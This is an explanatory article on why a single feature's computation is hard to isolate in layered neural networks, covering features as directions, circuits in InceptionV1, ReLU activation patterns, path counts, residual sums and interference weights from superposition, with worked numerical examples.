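# Why a feature's computation is hard to isolate in a layered neural network

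## What a feature is and how a layered network computes one

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an image or a stretch of text as a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a prediction. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the predictions are good, so nobody decides in advance what the middle layers will compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these layers compute from the trained network's weights and intermediate values.

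The field mostly describes networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a car wheel, with a strength that varies from one input to the next. Finding a feature is a separate task from explaining how the network computes it. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, explained that the second task is difficult in image networks because the calculation that leads from the pixels to any one feature is entangled with the calculations for all the others.

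### Layers, channels and kernels

A layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a weight matrix and usually adds a constant to each result. Each row of the matrix belongs to one neuron, whose result is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer then applies a nonlinearity to each result separately. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single one, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product.

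Suppose a layer has three neurons with weights (4, −1), (1, −3) and (1, 1), and its input is (1, 2). The weighted sums are 2, −5 and 3, so after ReLU the layer outputs (2, 0, 3). This is the layer's activation vector for that input, and the next layer takes it as input. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Researchers picture the activation vector as a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron.

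Many image networks use a more restricted kind of layer, the convolution. Its output is a stack of maps, one per channel, and each map records how active that channel is at every position in the image. To compute one output channel, the layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across each input channel. Each pair of input and output channels has its own kernel. At every position, the layer multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds them up. It then sums these results over all the input channels, adds a constant and applies the nonlinearity.

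Each weight in a kernel corresponds to an input position relative to the output position. For example, a 5×5 kernel with positive weights in its bottom rows and near-zero weights elsewhere raises the output channel at positions just above where the input channel is active. Because the same kernels apply at every position, researchers usually call a whole channel one neuron. Each position has its own activation vector, which lists the values of all channels there, so one image yields a grid of vectors.

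### A feature as a direction

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1, proposes that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of that layer's neurons. This is a looser claim than the simplest guess, which is that each neuron represents one feature. Olah and colleagues often found single neurons the most convenient directions to study, but their claim didn't depend on that.

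Write the direction as a vector f̂ of length one, and write F_l for the first l layers of the network, which together turn an input x into the activation vector of layer l. Hamblin and colleagues express the strength of the feature as a dot product:

f(x) = F_l(x) · f̂

A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With the activation vector (2, 0, 3) from above and the feature direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the feature's strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. When the direction runs along a coordinate axis, the feature is a single neuron. For example, the direction (0, 0, 1) gives the third neuron's value, 3.

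Suppose another input produces the activation vector (0, 0, 4.5). The feature's strength is again 3.6, although the first neuron has dropped to zero and the third has risen by half. Someone who watched either neuron alone would conclude that the feature's strength had changed.

### Why researchers moved from neurons to directions

Researchers began to look beyond individual neurons for features after finding neurons without a single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite it and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets in them, with no subtle property in common. They called such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If this is right, there should be directions in the layer's activation space that don't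 line up with any single neuron and that represent individual features more cleanly.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of a standard image classifier with 256 directions that a clustering algorithm had found in the layer's activation vectors. For each neuron and each direction, they collected the five images that activated it most strongly, then used a second network to score how alike those images looked. The directions scored higher than the neurons. The score is a rough measure, since it predicted human choices with an AUC of at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also measures only how similar a direction's top images look, not whether later layers use the direction.

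The tool that took over is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, an activation vector x becomes

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i(x) is its strength. The strength is slightly different from the dot product above. A typical autoencoder takes a dot product with a separately learned vector and then applies a ReLU, so that most features come out at exactly zero on any given input.

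Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier work had catalogued neurons there that each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations, though some orientations were missing. Several of the autoencoder features detected curves in those missing orientations. An autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on using many features at once, the third feature shrank and the two single-orientation features grew. Gorton offered these cases as examples and did not try to show systematically how common they are. Sparse autoencoders nonetheless spread quickly, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a comparison of vision models, calls them the dominant remedy for polysemantic neurons.

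The argument for directions is even stronger in language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this stream works. It starts as a vector that stands for the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Some layers are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and others are MLPs, which are blocks of neurons.

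The residual stream has no neurons of its own. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, and a feature in the stream has to be a direction that researchers find. Image transformers also have a residual stream, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same dictionary method to it.

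A sparse autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the network, but not the calculation between points. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, transcoders extend the sparse description to the computation itself. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for an MLP, trained to predict the MLP's output from its input.

### When one direction is too few

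Some features don't seem to fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a candidate feature with several coordinates is really a single feature. The candidate fails if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they separate into two parts that are either statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be, or never active together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. A candidate that can't be split in either way counts as irreducible.

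Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so they scored each candidate by how closely it met them. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles for sums such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

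The curve detectors of InceptionV1 may also be slices of one continuous shape. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with small blocks of directions. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or ordinary autoencoder feature had responded to only a narrow range of orientations. The missing detectors that Gorton found would then be further slices of the same shape. In DINOv3, a more recent image model, the average block used two to four dimensions even when sixteen were available.

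Researchers disagree about how to interpret these shapes. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekday circle by moving the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B around it at constant speed, starting from an early layer. The model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each weekday and quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states on a circle. This is evidence against treating the points in between as meaningful, though seven points on a circle still span two dimensions.

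For the arithmetic, the difference is small. A feature that fills a plane needs two dot products with the activation vector instead of one.

### Circuits and the car detector

If features are directions, the weights between two layers can be read as connections between features. Olah and colleagues used the word "circuit" for a set of features and the weighted connections between them. For two neurons in neighbouring layers, the connection is an entry of the weight matrix. For two other directions, it is the number you get by multiplying the matrix by one direction on each side. In a convolutional layer, the connection between two channels is a kernel, which can be viewed as a small picture.

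In InceptionV1, for example, a 5×5 kernel links an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. Its positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector's value rises when the early detector is active at successive points along that curve. Kernels from early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places, so when those detectors are active there, the later detector's value falls.

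Deeper in the network, one channel detects cars. Among its inputs are channels for windows and for wheels. The window kernel has its positive weights towards the top and the wheel kernel has them towards the bottom, and Hamblin and colleagues, describing the published drawing, add a third kernel from a channel for car bodies. Where an image has windows above and wheels below, the contributions add up to a large positive number, which passes through the ReLU unchanged. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, arrived at the same layout by another route. For each position in the detector's field of view they generated an image of what its weights there collectively respond to, and got window-like patterns above wheel-like ones. (The next layer up has no such clean detector. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.)

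This explanation is appealing because a person could have designed a car detector the same way, but the drawing shows only three of the car channel's many input channels. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies that choice, and how much of the channel's behaviour would survive if it had only those three kernels. We can't answer either question from the drawing. Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections in the curve detectors. Voss and colleagues explain that they generally look at the largest weights because at some point the small ones become impractical to inspect, and they say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights. Even a single kernel in these drawings can be a simplification, because many of the layers first reduce their input to fewer channels and then apply the larger kernels. The published pictures show the product of the two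 steps, which ignores the ReLU between them.

Researchers can test a drawing like this by ablation. They remove part of the network, or replace its output with zero, an average or its value on some other input, and measure what changes. Here, they could set every kernel that isn't in the drawing to zero and compare the car channel's values before and after on a few thousand photographs. This would show how much of them the three remaining kernels account for.

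Even with a perfect score on that test, the drawing would explain only one layer of how the network detects cars, because it starts from the wheel and window detectors and leaves them unexplained. *Curve Circuits* (2021) goes further for curves. It reverse-engineers the curve detectors from InceptionV1's weights and then rebuilds them by hand, and the hand-built neurons respond much like the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations. Curves are an easier case, however, because their detectors sit early in the network and consist mainly of simpler curve and line detectors. A wheel detector is further from the pixels, and each channel that feeds it has kernels and input channels of its own. Hamblin and colleagues warned that a diagram of the car detector extended back to the image could be too large to read unless it left a great deal out.

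## Why computing one feature takes every earlier layer

Anyone who extends the car diagram back to the pixels has to choose which of the earlier kernels to include. The equation for a feature's strength doesn't help with that choice:

f(x) = F_l(x) · f̂

The feature direction f̂ is a fixed list of numbers, and taking the dot product with it is a trivial last step. The rest of the computation is F_l, the whole of the first l layers. Hamblin and colleagues counted 12,864 kernels preceding just one channel in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier.

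Nothing in the network's architecture reserves any of these kernels' weights for a single feature f. The feature is a direction in layer l, so its value depends on the activation vector there, which depends on every earlier layer, down to the pixels. The other features of layer l are dot products with the same activation vector, so the neurons and weights that produce f also produce them. And because a nonlinearity follows every weighted sum, the weight matrices don't combine into a single matrix that computes f directly from the pixels.

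The last step of the computation is a small exception when the feature is a single channel, because the kernels that lead directly into that channel contribute to no other channel in the layer. The exception doesn't apply to a direction that mixes several neurons, since other directions mix the same neurons.

Some of these premises do more of the work than others. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows which.

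### A layer with two neurons

Suppose an image has two pixels, x1 and x2, and the network has one layer with two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

The layer represents two features:

f = (h1 + h2)/√2
g = (h1 − h2)/√2

Dividing by √2 gives both feature directions length one. They are orthogonal, so moving the activation vector along one doesn't change the other feature's value. There are two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition, but computing each feature still takes both neurons.

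When x1 is zero or more, h1 equals x1, and h2 equals x2 − x1 if x2 is larger and zero otherwise. Their sum is the larger of the two pixel values, so f = max(x1, x2)/√2. Neither neuron computes this maximum alone, because h1 doesn't depend on x2 and h2 is only the amount by which x2 exceeds x1.

The image (1, 3) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 2, so f is 3/√2, or about 2.12, and most of it comes through h2. The image (3, 1) gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, so f is again about 2.12, but all of it comes through h1. A researcher who tested only images like (3, 1) would conclude that h2 does not contribute to f, since deleting h2 doesn't change f for those images.

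Deleting h2 for the image (1, 3) cuts f from 2.12 to 0.71 and changes g from −0.71 to 0.71. Although f and g are orthogonal directions, they are computed from the same neurons, so we can't remove a neuron to get rid of g while keeping f. The smallest part of this network that computes f for every image is therefore the whole layer.

Rotating the activation space so that f̂ and ĝ become the coordinate axes changes how we describe the layer's output, but not how the network computes it. The activation vector for (1, 3) changes from (1, 2) to (2.12, −0.71), and f becomes the first coordinate. But the rotation happens after the ReLUs, which still act on the original two neurons, and computing the new first coordinate takes both of them.

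Rotating before the ReLUs would give a different network. Its first neuron would compute ReLU(x2)/√2, because x1 cancels out of the sum. For the image (3, 1), it would output 0.71, whereas f is 2.12.

Similarly, rotating a transformer's residual stream can't reduce the amount of computation that leads to a feature, because the rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### The same layer without its ReLUs

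Now remove the two ReLUs and leave everything else in place. The neurons become h1 = x1 and h2 = x2 − x1, and the features become

f = x2/√2
g = (2x1 − x2)/√2

Both neurons still feed both features, and the weights have not changed. But f now depends on a single pixel, and we can write down its whole computation without mentioning either neuron.

This works at any depth. If a network has no nonlinearities, then

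f(x) = f̂ᵀ W_l ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

plus a constant if the layers have constants. Here f̂ᵀ is the feature direction written as a row, and multiplying it by the matrices from left to right gives a single row with one number per pixel. That row is a template. To compute f, we lay the template over the image, multiply each pixel by the number on top of it, and add up. A network with a hundred layers gives a template of the same size as a network with two.

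A feature's computation is hard to isolate because features share weights and the network is nonlinear. Sharing alone would not make it hard. In a linear network, every weight can contribute to every feature, but each feature still has its own template, which can be found with one pass of matrix multiplication.

### A different template for each image

A ReLU network is closer to a linear one than it may seem. For any given input, we can treat each ReLU as a switch that multiplies its value by 1 or 0. Once we know how all the switches are set, the rest is linear. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, write this out exactly. In their form, with a feature direction added at the end, the value of f is

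f(x) = f̂ᵀ Γ_l W_l ⋯ Γ_2 W_2 Γ_1 W_1 x + c

Each Γ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which neurons in that layer are on. The number c is the sum of the constants that the layers add, each multiplied by every matrix that comes after it. Wei and colleagues prove that the formula holds for every input that turns on the same neurons. The formula also covers convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation (a rescaling step that is fixed once training ends).

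The two-neuron layer has four possible settings:

| Image | Neurons that are on | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > x1 | h1 and h2 | x2/√2 | (2x1 − x2)/√2 |
| x1 > 0, x2 ≤ x1 | h1 | x1/√2 | x1/√2 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 > x1 | h2 | (x2 − x1)/√2 | (x1 − x2)/√2 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ x1 | none | 0 | 0 |

The image (1, 3) falls in the top row, where the template for f uses only x2. The image (3, 1) falls in the row below, where f's template uses only x1. In that lower row, f and g have the same template even though their directions are orthogonal.

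*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes a network of this kind geometrically, as a tiling of its input space. Each tile is a convex polytope (a polygon in two dimensions), and on each tile the network applies one affine map, a linear map plus a constant. The maps agree where tiles meet, so the output is continuous.

For a single image, f has a template as simple as one in a linear network, but that template is valid only on the image's tile. To find the tile, we have to know the switches, and to know the switches, we have to run the earlier layers. So f still depends on those layers, because they determine which template applies.

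For a tiny network, we could list all the templates. Wei and colleagues wrote a program that does this for a bounded part of the input space by starting in one tile and moving from neighbour to neighbour until none are left. They also give an upper limit on the number of tiles a layer can produce. For m neurons and d inputs, it is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). Two neurons and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table. Ten neurons give at most 56 tiles with two inputs and 1,024 with ten. Each further layer can cut every tile into smaller ones.

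Trained networks have far fewer switch settings than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for a network with random starting weights, the average number of switch settings is at most the total number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Depth doesn't appear in that bound. In their experiments, the count stayed near the bound during training, even when they had the networks memorise data, which should raise the count. The bound keeps the count manageable for networks with two inputs, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and with an exponent that large the bound allows far more templates than anyone could list.

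Transformers have a second kind of switch in their attention layers. These layers consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and each copy information from some tokens to others. A head's attention pattern, which is how much it copies from each token, depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. They pointed out that we can run such a model once, record the attention patterns, and run it again with the patterns frozen. In the second run, the output scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens. As with the ReLUs, this gives a simple map for one text, and finding it takes a full run of the model.

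### Counting the routes

The template for an image is itself a sum. We can split it into routes, each of which starts at a pixel, passes through one neuron in every layer and ends at the feature. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, showed that a ReLU network's output, leaving out constants, is

Σ over routes of (pixel value) × (switches on the route) × (weights on the route)

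If any neuron along a route is off, the whole product is zero and the route contributes nothing.

A network with n inputs and L hidden layers of w neurons each has n × w^L routes from the inputs to a feature in the last hidden layer. If f is a direction in the third hidden layer and each layer has 100 neurons, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 routes from a single pixel to f. A fourth hidden layer before f would raise this to 100 million. Even if half the neurons in each of the three layers are off for some image, 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 routes remain active.

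The million routes to f all run over the same 20,100 weights, plus the 100 entries of f̂. Each weight between the first and second hidden layers lies on 100 of these routes, and each weight from the pixel lies on 10,000. Another feature g in the third layer also has a million routes, which differ from those of f only in the last step, where they use the entries of ĝ instead of f̂. We can't divide the weights into some for f and others for g, because both features use all of them.

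Routes can also cancel each other. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, where each route passes through one of two neurons and then a shared third. For the input (1, 4), all three neurons are on. The routes through one neuron contribute −x1 + x2, which is 3, and those through the other contribute −x1 − x2 + 4, which is −1. A leftover constant adds 1, so the output is 3. Adding the two formulas and the constant gives −2x1 + 5. The second input, x2, cancels out, although both sets of routes depend on it.

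For this reason, Lim and colleagues explain an output through selected routes. In the example, they keep the routes through the first neuron, because the network puts this input in the positive class and those routes push the output up. The explanation is easier to read but no longer matches the network's output, since the selected routes and the constant add up to 4 and the network outputs 3.

The million routes to a feature may not all matter. The equation contains all of F_l because the architecture allows any earlier weight to affect f, and it would still contain all of F_l if training had set most of those weights to zero. For example, if a network's neurons fell into two groups with zero weights between them, one for f and one for g, the second group would be irrelevant to f, but the equation would look the same. How much of the network a feature uses therefore depends on the trained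 weights. Hamblin and colleagues hypothesised that a sparse part of the network is usually enough to approximate the feature, and the equation doesn't rule that out.

### Adding up the routes with the switches ignored

A million routes are too many to inspect one by one, but they can be added together as though every switch were in the same position. This means multiplying the weight matrices of neighbouring layers and ignoring the nonlinearities between them. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues call the result "expanded weights". They usually compute it by taking gradients through the network after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one.

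Expanded weights can reveal structure that is hard to see one layer at a time. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects a black-and-white centre. Its strongest connections come from several detectors in the previous layer that each distinguish black and white from colour, and none of them explains the neuron alone. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights back through one more layer, they could see that the combined effect of these connections is to make the neuron respond to an absence of colour in the middle.

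The method breaks down for the network's boundary detectors. A boundary detector responds where a finely textured area meets a smooth one, no matter which side the texture is on. It combines two types of simpler detector, one for texture on the left and smoothness on the right, say, and one for the reverse. Write a for the amount of fine texture on the left and b for the amount on the right. A stripped-down version of the circuit is then

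boundary = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

which is the size of the difference between a and b. If a = 3 and b = 1, the boundary detector's value is 2, and adding texture on the left raises it. If a = 1 and b = 3, the value is again 2, but adding texture on the left now lowers it. Without the ReLUs, the formula becomes (a − b) + (b − a), which is zero for every image. According to the expanded weights, texture has no influence on a detector that responds to nothing else.

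Voss and colleagues found this in the real network. One neuron two layers before a boundary detector responds to fine texture and strongly influences the detectors in between, but almost none of that influence appears in the expanded weights from the neuron to the boundary detector.

Even partial cancellation can mislead. For the two-neuron layer, the expanded weights for f give the same template we got by removing the ReLUs, x2/√2. That template happens to be correct for the image (1, 3), but for (3, 1) it picks out the wrong pixel, because f there is x1/√2 and small changes in x2 have no effect.

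How much expanded weights lose in practice depends on how much of what a network has learned is in its switches. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. They imposed one network's switch settings on a second network of the same shape, then trained the second network's weights from scratch. When the settings came from a fully trained network, the second network did as well on new images as an ordinary ReLU network. Settings from an early stage of training gave worse results. They concluded that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its switches. That seems a little strong, since the second network still had to learn its weights, but the comparison shows that training puts a lot of information into the switches, which expanded weights leave out.

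Voss and colleagues mention a few ways around the problem. We can take the gradient for one image, which for a ReLU network gives the exact template for that image's tile. We can look for the largest gradient one neuron could have on another. Or we can collect gradients over many images and sort them into a few typical cases. For the boundary detector, this would give one case where texture on the left raises the value and another where it lowers it, which fairly describes what the detector does. They left developing these methods to a later article.

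### Networks that add up their layers

Many networks since 2015 have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Transformers get their residual stream this way. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what follows for image networks. Call the vector that enters the first block of layers x_0, the vector that enters the next block x_1, and so on, and write B_i(x_i) for what block i adds. After L blocks the vector is

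x_L = x_0 + B_0(x_0) + B_1(x_1) + … + B_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

In a network without skip connections, the corresponding formula is a long product of matrices with ReLUs in between. A sum is much friendlier, because a dot product distributes over it:

f = x_0 · f̂ + B_0(x_0) · f̂ + B_1(x_1) · f̂ + … + B_{L−1}(x_{L−1}) · f̂

Each term is a number, one block's direct contribution to the feature. We can rank the blocks by these numbers and see which ones raised or lowered f for a given image.

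The sum is exact only if nothing but the additions changes the vector. The first residual networks applied a ReLU after every addition, so the sum is only approximate for them. Kaiming He and colleagues later moved that ReLU inside the blocks, mainly because very deep networks then train more easily. Their image networks also contain two or three blocks that change the size of the vector, where the input doesn't pass through unchanged. The residual stream of a transformer has no nonlinearity on it, so the sum holds exactly. But each layer normalises its input from the stream, using a scale factor that depends on the whole vector.

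It would be easy to read the formula as a division of labour in which each block computes its own part of f. But the term for block 5 contains x_5, which is the sum of everything that blocks 0 to 4 added, and the block is nonlinear, so we can't split its output into one part for each of them. With two blocks, the full expression is

x_2 = x_0 + B_0(x_0) + B_1(x_0 + B_0(x_0))

and B_0 appears twice, once in its own term and once inside the term for B_1.

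A block can be necessary for a feature even if its direct contribution to that feature is 0. Let the vector start as (2, 0, 0). The first block reads the first entry and adds the same amount to the second, giving (2, 2, 0). The next block reads the second entry and adds three times that amount to the third, giving (2, 2, 6). If the feature direction is the third axis, then f = 6, and the direct contributions are 0 from the starting vector, 0 from the first block and 6 from the next block. But without the first block, the second entry would still be 0, so the next block would add nothing and f would be 0.

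Skip connections also reduce the damage from deleting a layer. The signal can pass through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes. The 110-layer network that He and colleagues tested has 54 blocks, which makes about 18 quadrillion routes. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports that whole layers can be deleted from such a network without hurting its performance. Deleting a block removes only the half of the routes that pass through it. AlexNet and VGG have no skip connections, so deleting any layer alters the only route through the network.

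This is the clearest evidence here that a feature can depend on a layer without that layer being important. Every deleted layer was part of F_l for all the features above it, yet the network's performance hardly depended on it. The result covers only the network's final performance, so individual features could have changed a good deal while the classification stayed the same.

Elhage and colleagues found a similar but limited effect in a transformer with two attention layers, where information can pass through one attention head and then another. The number of such pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube, so they could matter a great deal in a deep model. To measure their effect in the small model, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and ran the model several times, each time letting information pass through one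 more head in succession. The pairs improved the model's predictions only slightly, but the researchers expected them to matter more in larger models.

However, freezing the attention patterns hides the effect one head can have on where another attends. Some second-layer heads in the same model continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it. To find the right position, they use the output of a first-layer head that marks each position with the token just before it. This first-layer head contributes little directly to the prediction, but without it the second-layer heads could not find the token to copy.

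## Sharing earlier parts, sharing neurons and sharing weights

The second-layer heads in that example share the first-layer head because they all depend on its output. Much of the sharing inside a neural network has no such reason, but people call all of it entanglement. The word covers at least three conditions: two features may depend on the same earlier detector, one neuron may respond to unrelated things, or the connections between features may overlap because the features have to fit into too few dimensions. These conditions have different causes, and a method that fixes one can leave the others unchanged.

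### Two features, one wheel detector

Cars and buses both have wheels, so a network that recognises both can compute one wheel feature and use it for both. This reuse is useful because several later features depend on the same earlier feature, and each would be less accurate without it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, measure how widely a network reuses a feature by what they call its feature influence. Their features are either present or absent. A feature's influence is the number of later features it can change, where a later feature counts if switching the earlier one on or off changes it for at least one setting of all the others. Take two simple rules:

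car = wheels AND low roof
bus = wheels AND long row of windows

The wheel feature has an influence of 2, and the roof and window features have an influence of 1 each.

Deleting the wheel detector would ruin both the car feature and the bus feature, because a correct circuit for either one includes it. This sharing doesn't make the circuits untidy. If we gave each circuit its own copy of the detector, no weight would serve both, but neither circuit would be smaller or easier to understand.

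### One neuron, unrelated features

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is a different matter, because a car detector has no use for cat faces. Superposition could explain such a neuron, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and no ReLU, and represents two features in these directions:

cat: (0.6, 0.8)
car: (0.8, −0.6)

A cat of strength 1 sets the first neuron to 0.6, and a car of strength 1 sets it to 0.8, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic. The strengths of both features can still be recovered exactly because their directions are orthogonal. If both features are present at strength 1, the activation vector is (1.4, 0.2), and its dot product with each direction is exactly 1.

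As Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation is enough to make neurons polysemantic, so they define superposition by the feature directions instead. In their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each feature back to within a stated error. The smallest example stores two features on one line. Let their strengths be x1 and x2, both zero or more, and let the network keep only the number

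h = x1 − x2

When only one of the features is active, ReLU(h) returns x1 and ReLU(−h) returns x2, so both features can be read from a single dimension. When both are active at equal strength, h is 0 and both outputs are 0. This happens less often when the features are rarer. Shi and colleagues report that the share of variance a ReLU decoder fails to explain approaches zero as the features become rarer, whereas a linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

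With more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that there are more features than neurons. For the rotated cat and car, finding the right directions is enough to read the features, but it doesn't separate the neurons that compute them. Hamblin and colleagues worked on that problem by pruning the inputs to a polysemantic channel. For features in superposition, even reading along the right direction for one feature picks up a little of the others.

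Two neighbouring fields use similar terms to describe how a layer's output is arranged, rather than how its features are computed. In vision science, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) described object recognition as untangling. As an object turns or its lighting changes, the neural activity it causes traces out a curved surface in activation space. In the eye's first responses, the surfaces of different objects are folded together, and later stages of the visual system separate them until a flat boundary can divide one object from the rest. In machine learning, "disentangled" representation learning tries to give each independent source of variation in the data, such as an object's position, size or colour, its own coordinate. A network could do both and still compute all its features with the same neurons and weights.

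### Five features in two dimensions

When two layers both represent their features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. This weight superposition is the hardest of the three conditions to deal with because it remains even if researchers have found every feature direction correctly.

Suppose a network has five features, A to E, and only has to copy each of them to the next layer. If every feature had its own dimension, this would take five connections, each with a weight of 1. If the values have to pass through a space with only two dimensions, the best the network can do is give each feature a direction pointing to a different corner of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees from its neighbors.

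To copy the features, the network adds up the directions of the active ones, each multiplied by its strength. It then takes the dot product of the sum with each direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The virtual weight from one feature to another is therefore the dot product of their directions, which for unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. From A, the virtual weights are

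| To A | To B | To C | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

and the other four features have the same pattern, shifted around the circle.

The network was only supposed to copy its five features, so the intended table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. That table has rank 5, but any table of weights that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2, so some extra connections are unavoidable. Training can change which ones appear but can't remove them all. Someone who read this table as a circuit diagram would mistake them for part of the intended computation and conclude that A weakly excites its two neighbours and strongly inhibits the other two features.

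A constant of −0.31 hides most of the damage:

| Active features, each at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, which is too low. No other feature appears, because A's neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 and the ReLU sets the negative values at C and D to zero. When two neighbouring features are active together, both come through at full strength, because each adds 0.31 to the other and cancels the 0.31 that is subtracted.

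A and C are 144 degrees apart, and the network fails badly when both are present. Each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero. B, which lies between them, is absent from the input, but it receives 0.31 from each and comes out at 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31.

If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a single active feature is about a hundred times as common as a pair like A and C. So the network can handle five features instead of the two it would otherwise have room for, but it makes a serious mistake on rare inputs.

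The individual connections also differ in how much harm they do. If the network's loss is its squared error, deleting only the virtual weight from A to B corrects the false B when A and C are active, but reduces B from 1 to 0.69 when A and B are active. These changes have equal and opposite effects on the loss, and the two pairs are equally common, so the weight makes no difference on average (leaving aside inputs with three or more active features). The weight from A to C only does harm. It matters only when both features are active, and it then reduces C from 0.69 to 0.

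### Interference weights in toy models

Connections like these are known as interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in small networks whose intended circuits they knew in advance. Their simplest network has the same form as the pentagon, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

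Here x is the list of feature strengths, W compresses it into the smaller space, its transpose Wᵀ expands it again, and WᵀW is the table of virtual weights. Researchers had previously used this network to study how features are stored. Olah and colleagues treated it as 100 tiny circuits, each copying one feature.

Interference has two proposed definitions. The first takes as ideal the weights of a larger network in which the features don't have to share dimensions. Interference is the difference between these ideal weights and the original network's virtual weights. Under the second definition, a virtual weight is interference if deleting it alone doesn't increase the loss.

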